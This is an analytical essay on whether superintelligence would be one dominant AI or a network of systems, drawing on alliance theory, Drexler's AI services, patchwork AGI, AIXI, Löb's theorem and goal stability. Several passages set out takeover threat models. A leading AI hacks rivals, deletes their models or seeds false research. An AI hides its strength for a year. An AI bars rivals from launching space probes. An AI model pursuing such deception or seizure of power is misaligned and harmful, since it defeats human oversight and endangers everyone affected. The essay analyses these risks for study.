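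The coalition also has limited time to act if A grows faster than the others. If A doubles every six months and the others every year, A will equal the other three combined after about seven months. The three have until then to notice the danger, agree on a plan and carry it out. If all four grow at the same rate, their shares never change and the coalition has no such deadline.

Adding up the totals also assumes that the allies fight together. Under Lanchester's square law, a classic model of combat, an army's fighting strength rises with the square of its size. If A fights the others one at a time, it beats all three, because its strength is 1,600 (40 squared) and their separate strengths add up to only 1,250. If they fight together, their strength is 3,600 (60 squared) and they win easily. The law describes exchanges of aimed fire, and nobody knows whether conflict between AIs would resemble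 that, but it shows how much a coalition can lose by acting late or separately.

### When states balance and when they don't

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to side against the strongest power, because no world government will protect them if that power turns on them. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argued that states respond to threat, not just power, so they also consider how near a power is, how good it is at attacking and what it seems to want. By the same reasoning, a leading AI that looked harmless might face little opposition while it grew.

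Balancing worked, though slowly, against revolutionary France and Napoleon. European powers formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815, and France beat the first five, often by making peace with one member at a time. Balancing failed in ancient China, where the state of Qin used bribes and separate deals to break up the alliances against it and had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC.

Qin may not be much of an exception. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems over more than two thousand years. Their findings contradict any theory that such systems naturally tend towards balance, which seriously weakens the case for treating coalitions as a near-certain defence against a lone superintelligence.

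Wohlforth had earlier explained why states might stop balancing even when the theory seems to call for it. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that after the Soviet collapse the United States led in so many kinds of power, and by so much, that other states could not match it without sacrifices they were unwilling to make. Geography also helped the United States. Its most likely challengers were neighbours of one another in Europe and Asia, so any that armed itself heavily would alarm the others before it could threaten America.

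A leader with much less than half of all power can still be too strong for a coalition to restrain. Suppose the leader has a share *s* of all power, and the allies, who hold the rest, can use only a fraction *e* of their combined strength. The coalition is stronger as long as *e*(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, which means that *s* must be below *e*/(1 + *e*). If the allies waste nothing, they can restrain any leader with less than half of the world's power. If they waste a third of their strength on delays and quarrels, the limit falls to 40%, exactly A's share. If they waste half, it falls to a third.

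But an AI that no coalition could match would still be far from a lone superintelligence. The United States in 1999 had the kind of lead that Wohlforth described, yet it could not dictate to Russia, which had enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. Weaker AIs might likewise survive, even if they couldn't defeat the leader, because it would lose more than it gained by attacking them.

The comparison with states could understate or overstate the chance that rival AIs would unite against a leader. AIs may be much better than eighteenth-century diplomats at spotting a growing threat and negotiating quickly. But an AI might also double its power in six months while its rivals take a year, which no European state could do. Coalitions work when their members can agree before the leader outgrows them, and it isn't clear whether AI would make that easier or harder.

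### Surprise attacks and slow alliances

A leader that expects its rivals to form a coalition may strike first. It could break into their computers and delete their models, or introduce small faults that take months to find. It might also fill the research literature with convincing false results. Gaining political influence or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long if they were only months behind.

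Defenders would have some advantages. In a close race, their AIs would be nearly as good as the attacker's. Defenders could work openly while the attacker had to hide, and they could keep copies of their models offline. These advantages may not be enough, though, because nobody knows how good a superintelligence would be at breaking into computers.

In the earlier example, if a defender's strength counts double, A's 40 points can't overcome B's 25, which are now worth 50. If an attacker's strength counts double, B could beat A without help by striking first. Easy attack therefore endangers the leader too, since the leader is the obvious first target. But it also makes it hard for several rivals to survive for long, and the eventual winner might be whoever moved first.

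Distrust among the coalition's members may be a bigger obstacle than attack. Each member would prefer that the others confront A, and each has to worry that another will accept A's bribe. If people still control the AIs, companies and perhaps hostile governments also have to agree, which may take longer than seven months. AIs that can inspect one another's minds would find promises easier to believe, but a rival is unlikely to allow an inspection that also reveals its weaknesses.

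The rivals may not know that they need a coalition. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best plan is to pretend to be weaker than it is for a year. But competitors with similar systems would have a rough idea of what was possible, and large data centres are hard to hide. A better algorithm running on the same chips would be much harder to detect, so the coalition argument is weakest when a lead comes from a secret discovery.

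Hanson relied more on law than on alliances. He thought AIs would want to preserve property rights and the institutions that enforce them, because these would also keep the peace among the AIs. Yudkowsky doubted that such institutions would protect humans. The institutions could still help preserve rivalry among the AIs, as long as no AI is strong enough to ignore the courts.

### Who gets to space

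Several AIs could survive on Earth and still miss out on almost all the resources available in the long run, because nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use lies outside the solar system. The usual proposal for reaching it is a self-copying probe, a machine that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards. Whoever settles a region first may keep it, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances to dislodge an AI that had been preparing its defences for a long time.

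One AI could end up with most of the reachable universe without conquering its rivals if it could stop them from launching probes. It might stop them by controlling most of the sun's energy and leaving them too little for serious expeditions. It may therefore take less to gain a decisive advantage in space than on Earth.

But it would have to enforce the ban for a very long time. Settlements in distant galaxies might take thousands or even millions of years to become secure, and until then a rival that evaded the ban could still compete for them. An AI that wasn't strong enough to eliminate its rivals would probably struggle to hold them back for that long. The rivals would also know what they stood to lose, which would give them a stronger reason to combine against it than almost any dispute on Earth. The AIs could instead divide space in proportion to their power at home, so that A received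 40% and D 15%. But D would have to trust A to keep the bargain for as long as settling space took.

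## The case that superintelligence will be a collective of many systems

Hanson and Christiano expected several very capable AIs to compete with one another. Other writers doubt that any single system has to be superintelligent. They think superhuman ability may belong to a large network of AIs, much as a company of thousands can build an airliner that no single engineer could. If they are right, it may not make sense to ask which system will win, because no one system would be the superintelligence.

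Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence excluded companies, but by 2014, in *Superintelligence*, he allowed for a collective kind made up of many lesser minds.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler starts from what AI companies sell, mostly services such as translation and image recognition, whereas most early writing on superintelligence was about a mind with goals of its own. An AI service does a limited task with limited time and resources, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. Drexler's example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends once it has translated the text, so it doesn't need a plan that extends into next year.

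Drexler argues that services could also do AI research, which could lead to superintelligence without an agent that improves itself. Research consists of separate tasks, such as proposing a network design, writing the code and testing the result. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the options. Each discovery improves the basic components of AI, which the research services then use to make further discoveries. Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, because no system has to rewrite itself.

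Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". The collection can be general even if every service in it is narrow, because some of the services develop new ones. A customer who needs a service that doesn't exist can ask these to build it. People would still choose the goals, with help from services that interpret requests, suggest designs and monitor the results.

Drexler thought dangerous agents were possible. He expected them to become easier to build, but only once the world had superintelligent-level services, including security services that might contain them. He also thought few people would want such agents, because services could already do anything useful that an agent could.

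His model is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues make a related recommendation to combine agents with deliberately limited abilities and budgets. Even if this is excellent advice, developers may not take it, so it could be a poor forecast.

The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but argues that it missed foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had the impression from the report that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant this. In practice, the same model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract. People can still sell these as separate services, but the difficulty of combining many skills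 in one system is no longer much of a reason to expect separate systems.

### One task through a patchwork

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any mental task that people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. It notes that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason like a PhD student about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also have different tools and supporting software, which make them better at some jobs and often worse at others. A group of agents could therefore cover one another's weaknesses.

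Their example is a financial report. Suppose an investor asks Agent A for an analysis of a company. A asks Agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and news to work out trends. A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. If no agent could do one of the steps, A could divide that step further or ask several agents to work on it together.

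Errors can also spread through the network in this example. If C misreads a figure, D will calculate the wrong trend and A may include it in the report. If searching, reading, analysing and combining each go right 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the report will be right about 81% of the time. A job with twenty such steps would be right only about 36% of the time. Long jobs therefore need agents that check the work of others, which takes time and money.

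A network might not need a coordinator like A. Agents could find one another in public directories and buy the skills they lack. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already help agents use outside tools and pass work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The agents could also hire people, for example to inspect a warehouse. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people did only narrow jobs.

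A patchwork AGI could emerge slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a much better coordinator. People might not notice at first, because no developer would have built the whole thing or tested it. (Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for agent markets, among other safeguards.)

Their hypothesis concerns the first AI to reach roughly human level, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would also be a patchwork. The gaps in what individual agents can do may also be closing, which would reduce the need to combine them. When they proposed the hypothesis, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, has since estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks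 that take a person at least sixteen hours.

### Why a network may cost less

Even if one system could do everything, using it for everything might be wasteful. Suppose a general model costs $10 per task, while a specialist costs $1 and succeeds nine times out of ten. If a business can spot the failures for free, it can try the specialist first and send only the failures to the general model, paying an average of $2 per task. This combination stays cheaper than using the general model alone until the general model's price falls to about $1.11.

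Tomašev and colleagues think this kind of saving will create demand for a great many specialised agents and for software to send each task to the right one. They describe AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work. This economy could take a while to arrive. Electricity and computers lowered measured productivity at first because businesses had to reorganise before they benefited. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse.

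The saving is a good reason to expect many systems in everyday work, but it is weaker evidence about who will hold power. A company looking for a better AI algorithm, or defending itself against a hostile state, might pay ten times as much for a slightly better answer. In the example above, one task in ten still goes to the general model. If AI research is among those tasks, the model's owner could gain a large lead even while most of the economy uses cheap specialized models.

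### How a group might become superintelligent

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Under its definition, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar this high partly to avoid having to say exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins.

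One of their four routes to ASI is many human-level agents working together. (The others are more computing and data, a new kind of AI, and recursive improvement, and all four could happen at once.) The agents might form something like a fully automated company, with plans held by the company as a whole. They might also trade in a market, where prices would guide their work without anyone understanding the overall result. In either case, specialisation could lead to more specialisation. Agents that specialise use fewer resources for the same work. The freed resources can support more agents, and a larger group has room for more specialists.

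This supports the patchwork view, though not independently. Franklin worked on both papers, and most of the people behind them work at Google DeepMind.

Genewein and colleagues also think groups of AIs could be more centralised than human organisations, because copies of one agent can share a goal and exchange information very quickly. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can listen to everyone. If each manager can supervise ten people, it takes six layers below the chief executive to reach a million workers. An AI chief executive might be able to communicate with all million directly.

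An organisation of AIs could probably be much flatter than a human one of the same size, but it would still need some layers of management. If a million workers each sent a thousand-word report every day, an AI chief executive would have a billion words a day to read. It could copy itself to share the reading, but the copies would then have to summarise what they had read for one another, which would recreate some of the layers.

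It is less clear how much a group gains from adding members. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the speed-up from dividing a job among *n* workers as 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*), where *p* is the fraction of the work they can do at once. If *p* is 90%, ten agents finish about five times as fast as one. A thousand finish just under ten times as fast, and ten times is the limit however many agents are added. Research often involves waiting for one result before choosing the next experiment, so a huge group might be no faster than a fairly large one. But the formula covers only speed, and a group whose members know different things might also find answers that no member would have found alone in any amount of time.

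### Whether a distributed superintelligence already exists

*Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that a distributed superintelligence is already here, because AI models and agents collectively have abilities that no single model has. It points to millions of models, agents and applications, and to the speed and low cost at which machines can copy and spread ordinary intelligence.

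That is good evidence that AI is widespread and that governments will find it hard to keep track of, but much weaker evidence of superintelligence. The four agents that wrote the financial report could do together what none of them could do alone, but a competent human analyst could have written the same report. A superintelligent group would have to outperform the best people in nearly every field, and Genewein and colleagues would require it to outperform very large teams of them. Having many agents isn't enough to show superintelligence either, since a million agents that each serve a different customer may never combine their work.

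Tomašev and colleagues suggest how researchers could gather stronger evidence. They could record the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely complete, then check that no member could complete them alone and that the tasks cover many fields. They could also look for clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information over long periods. RAND's summary of its paper contains no such measurements. Tomašev and colleagues, writing less than a year earlier, said explicitly that their proposals concerned a future network, not the agents of the time.

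Some recent achievements look superhuman, at least in speed. Genewein and colleagues mention one AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, another that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a third that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But particular companies and researchers set up these runs for particular purposes. The runs are evidence of what a strong model can do, perhaps as a team of copies under one direction, rather than evidence that the world's scattered agents add up to anything comparable.

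People and machines together already do things far beyond any individual, but so did the world economy in 1950. If that is enough to count as superintelligence, the claim that superintelligence will be collective is true but has little to do with AI.

### Whether agents would do better than services

Drexler's prediction that few people would want agents with open-ended goals looks doubtful now that AI companies compete to build more independent agents. Customers may prefer an agent they can tell to "make me money" over a catalogue of services they must choose from and combine. A single agent can also keep track of the whole situation, whereas a network may lose information each time one system hands work to another.

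An AI that acts without waiting for human approval also has the advantage of speed. If an attacker's AI changes tactics every few seconds, a defender who has to approve each response will probably lose. Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for decisions such as where to build a factory, because a day spent on human approval hardly matters. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, or for any decision so complicated that the person approving it can't follow the reasons. And someone who believed that an agent could take over the world for them might still want one even if they had Drexler's services.

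This is a bigger problem for Drexler's services than for the patchwork hypothesis, which already assumes that the collective's members are agents. If agents outcompete services, the result could still be a network of agents. To replace that network, a single agent would have to outperform any group of agents, including groups of its own copies. That is hard to believe for work that divides easily, because an agent with enough computing power could get more done by copying itself.

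### Many agents, few models

A group of agents can be less varied than its size suggests. A legal assistant and a coding assistant may be the same foundation model with different instructions and tools. Copies of a model can divide up a large job, but they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing an error in a contract. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they are copies that always miss the same things, the chance is still 10%, no better than with one reviewer. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much cleverer a group of similar language models can become by working together, even if they start with different instructions.

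Shared models also concentrate control. A company that runs a popular model on its own computers can change or switch off every agent that depends on it, so a few people could control what looks like a busy market. Companies have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which are already widespread, according to the RAND paper. How distributed a collective is therefore depends partly on whether someone else can change or switch off the models its members run on.

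### When a group counts as one agent

Drexler objected to the assumption that a system made of superintelligent-level agents would act as a single agent. Sometimes it might, though, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer criteria for judging when it would. In *Group Agency* (2011), they describe an agent as something that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on those representations to pursue those aims. A company or a court can therefore be an agent without having a brain. Any agent must keep its views and aims reasonably consistent, or it can't act on them.

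This is harder for groups than it sounds. Suppose three AIs run a company and decide everything by majority vote. They agree to launch a product only if it is safe and will sell.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2 | Yes | No | No |
| AI 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each AI's views are consistent, the group contradicts itself by concluding that the product is safe and will sell, and then declining to launch it. List and Pettit showed in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions depend on one another like this, no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers for every possible combination of members' views.

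The company could solve the problem by having the AIs vote only on safety and sales and letting those answers determine the decision. It would then launch the product, even though two of the three AIs think it shouldn't. List and Pettit argue that a group that forms its views this way has a mind of its own in a meaningful sense, because its conclusions can differ from those of most of its members.

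By this standard, the four agents that wrote the financial report are barely a group agent. Agent A keeps track of the goal for a while, but nothing remains of the group once the report is finished. If A had a lasting memory, a permanent goal such as increasing a fund's value, and the authority to settle conflicts between the others, the four would look much more like one agent. A market usually doesn't meet the standard, however many agents trade in it, because the market as a whole has no aim and nothing makes the traders' views consistent.

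Copies of one model don't automatically form a collective, since two copies could work for opposite sides in a lawsuit. Being able to communicate may not be enough either. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes OpenAI agents that called their joint effort a "collective" while others refused to take part.

Real groups meet List and Pettit's conditions to different degrees, and a network could go from barely meeting them to fully meeting them as its coordinator gained memory and authority. Some groups that are single agents, such as parish councils, have little power. But a superintelligent network that was one agent and had no rivals would be a lone superintelligence with many parts. The reasons Genewein and colleagues give for expecting AI groups to be unusually centralised are also reasons to take that possibility seriously. In that case, it would again make sense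 to ask who wins, though the answer would depend less on which member was cleverest than on who or what set the group's aims.

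## Whether a single, maximally capable mind is a coherent idea

A network of AIs that acts as one agent could be a lone superintelligence, but people often imagine a single mind that is as capable as a mind can be. That idea assumes that minds can be ranked with one at the top, and that a system big enough to run the world could remain a single mind. Both assumptions have problems, some of them mathematical, but most of these problems weaken the idea of a lone superintelligence less than they first seem to.

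### A score for every agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to rank all minds. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an intelligent player would eventually notice and start guessing two.

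An agent's overall score adds up its results in every game of this kind that a computer could run:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each observation and reward |
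| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine" |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, but we would think someone who answered 58 was being perverse.

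Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. This ranking is reasonable for a measure of generality, but it shows that a high score is not the same as the ability to win a particular contest.

The highest-scoring agent is a theoretical one called AIXI. At each turn, AIXI considers every environment in E, weighted by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. To be sure of having found the shortest program, you would need to know whether shorter ones that are still running will ever finish, and there is no general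 way to find out. Even if K were known, working through the futures would take far too long. The measure itself can't be computed either, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

Ordinary programs can get close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that a program could memorise what AIXI would do for a long enough opening stretch, after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. But no program reaches the top score, so for every program there is a slightly better one. There is therefore no "most capable machine possible", just as there is no largest number below one. If memory were limited, there would be a best program, since a computer of a given size can hold only a finite number of different programs, but a bigger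 computer might run a better one.

### How much the ranking depends on the reference machine

The reference machine is rather like a programming language, and an environment with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Switching languages lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator between them, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

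Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin AIXI. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, however silly, there is an environment that is normal while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program, so AIXI starts by assigning it a high probability. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward for doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never learns that doing so would not end its rewards. If the rule is to get only every third digit right when predicting ones and zeros, AIXI will get a third of them right, while someone tossing a coin would get about half.

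We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the test so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose the test gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment where AIXI's usual first move leads to no reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward forever. Then AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

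They call the machines in their proofs "unnatural", and nobody would pick one in practice, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. One attempt favoured machines that others can imitate with short translators, but the calculation never settles on an answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from one that we already trust, but we would still have to decide which machine to trust.

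Some critics wouldn't start from simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them.

AIXI's underlying problem is that it explores too little to correct its initial beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration eases this. Leike and Hutter discuss a version of AIXI that explores more, but it doesn't seem like a perfect mind, because it has to keep trying things that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

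### Far better than all rivals

These results count strongly against the idea that there is one correct ranking of minds with a definite winner, but much less against the idea of a lone superintelligence. This is because the weights given to different abilities affect how two minds rank only when each is better than the other at something.

Suppose system A scores 90 at hacking and 40 at persuasion, while system B scores 60 and 80. If the two skills count equally, B has the higher average, 70 to 65. If hacking counts three times as much, A has the higher average, 77.5 to 65. But a system C that scores 95 and 90 beats both whatever the weights.

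Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent can beat another in this way across *all* computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, someone could invent an environment that rewards the weaker one and punishes the stronger. But to take control of the world, an AI only has to be better than its rivals at a limited number of things, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons, running factories and winning people over. So "far better than all its rivals at what matters" is a coherent description that doesn't depend on a reference machine.

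Real environments can sometimes resemble the invented ones, though. For example, a coalition that forms against whoever is in the lead punishes an agent for being strong.

### Whether a mind could hold together

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may become vastly more powerful than humans, but argues that anything so powerful could not remain one agent with one set of goals. It argues that minds and states are only ever partly unified, and mostly while they struggle against something outside themselves. An AI that tried to rule everything would have to keep its original goals and avoid splitting into factions, such as "us-west" and "us-east" data centres in an armed dispute. The essay presents both as doubtful.

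The essay argues that goals are unstable because success changes the world they were made for. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but according to the essay, their success has made the idea ambiguous and sometimes harmful. An AI that transformed the world in a few years would strain its own concepts much more. Factions would arise because some questions can only be settled by trying out both answers. A superintelligence might not know whether to rely on something like heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology, and if it built both on a large scale, the two would compete for land and resources. Armies, spy agencies and rich cities also have their own interests, even when they agree on ultimate values. Once there is no outside enemy, every part of the system has more to gain by fighting the others, and the essay concludes that "taking over the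 world is fatal".

The point about concepts seems right, at least for goals as vague as liberty. The point about factions depends more on how people behave. The head of a navy fights for ships partly because her career and her friends are in the navy. An AI could run its nanotechnology project with a copy of itself that has no such attachments and would shut the project down if the evidence went against it. The copy might still misjudge the evidence, because it would see its own project's results more closely than those of other projects. That could lead to many bad decisions even if the copies never fought each other.

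The historical evidence is also more mixed than the essay suggests. With little threat from abroad, the Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan largely at peace for about two and a half centuries, a long time for a regime run by people prone to quarrel. Their rule collapsed only after foreign warships arrived.

Even if the essay is right, its conclusion is mainly about how long a lone superintelligence would last. A system that ruled for a century and then collapsed would still have decided what happened to everyone alive when it took over. The essay is not reassuring about their fate, since it predicts that AI, if it works, will cause human extinction with or without a singleton.

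### Trusting a successor

The essay also lists Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Tarski's undefinability theorem, the halting problem and Löb's theorem as signs that no reasoning system can fully model its own consequences. All four concern what a formal system can prove, define or compute about itself. Roughly, Gödel showed that a consistent system that can do basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and Tarski showed that such a system can't define truth for its own language. The halting problem is undecidable, which means no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

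Löb's theorem matters most here because it affects an AI building a better version of itself. It shows that a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P.

An AI that acts only when it has proved the action safe can't approve a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can give that guarantee only for actions it can already prove safe itself. LessWrong's entry *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle ("tiling" means that an agent repeatedly builds similar or better versions of itself). One way around it is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, which the AI can vouch for, but a chain that starts with axioms that can be weakened only ten times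 must end after ten successors.

The essay says that work on the problem by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has effectively failed. A small group's failure over twenty years is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it is far from proof that nobody can solve it. There has been progress with different assumptions. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results about which properties persist in agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they weigh outcomes by their probability instead of demanding proof.

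The essay's argument about cooperation is weaker. Löb's theorem makes it possible for two AIs that can read each other's source code to cooperate by proving that each will cooperate, but the essay treats these same theorems as an immediate obstacle. Suppose two programs each get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

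The two programs cooperate, although it looks as if they would wait forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to programs with limited time and memory. Today's neural networks are too messy for anyone to prove much about them, so this isn't a practical way to keep the peace between AIs in two data centres, but the mathematics doesn't rule one out.

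People often trust their successors without proof. A superintelligence could likewise test a new version on millions of cases and accept a small risk that the redesign would spoil its goals. Whether the goals last depends on how small the risk is and how often the AI takes it. If the risk is one in a thousand per redesign, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. If it is one in a million, they have a 99.9% chance. The theorems don't establish which risk is closer to the truth.

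### Delays between distant parts

The speed of light also makes it difficult for a very large mind to be single. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, a distance of about 20,000 kilometres. A processor running at a billion steps a second completes 67 million steps in that time, and twice as many before it could receive a reply. Distant parts of a world-spanning AI must therefore act partly on their own.

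For an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, those 67 milliseconds would feel like nearly nineteen hours. A brain has no comparable problem, because a signal can cross it in roughly the time a neuron needs to fire a few times. A machine running at a billion steps a second could be no more than three metres wide if it were to be as tightly connected, assuming that means a signal can cross it in about ten steps.

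A superintelligence that covered the planet probably wouldn't have one stream of thought. It could still be a singleton, since Bostrom's definition requires only effective control by a single decision-making agency. Spain governed much of the Americas for about three centuries, although letters took months to arrive. When royal orders no longer fitted the circumstances, its officials there would say "I obey but do not comply". An AI could give its distant parts the same goals and a plan for most situations, but they would still sometimes act on different information. One might fire on a target that another had just decided to spare. Sharing the information usually settles disagreements of this kind, but it doesn't usually settle disagreements about goals. Goals have more time to drift apart over longer distances, and a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

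### Keeping the same goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years or more. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their successors want something slightly different. Software has no natural lifespan, and a computer can copy it exactly.

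Errors in copying are easy to control. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of a file and compares them regularly, going with the majority wherever they differ. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any one copy between checks, the majority will be wrong about a given bit roughly three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Each extra pair of copies takes the same amount of storage as the last and makes errors far rarer.

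This protects the file from damage, but it doesn't preserve the file's meaning. A perfect copy of the American constitution, for example, would not settle what liberty requires in a world of digital minds. Current neural networks also have no separate file of goals. Any goals they have are mixed up with what they know, so further learning can change both.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a way to deal with this. An AI could store its entire original self and run a copy whenever a hard question came up, so that the copy could apply the original values to the new situation. No human founder has ever had anything nearly as good. But the copy would have to rely on the AI's successors to describe a world it had never seen, and they might learn to phrase their questions to get the answers they wanted. Exact copying makes very long-lasting goals possible, which is enough to reject the essay's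 claim that stable values are "just impossible". It is weaker evidence that an AI that keeps learning would actually have stable values.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Experiments on current models can't show how a superintelligence would behave, but they can show whether consistency tends to come with capability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently getting the same wrong result or by being erratic. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

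error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer to 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was still much more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter half.

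The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

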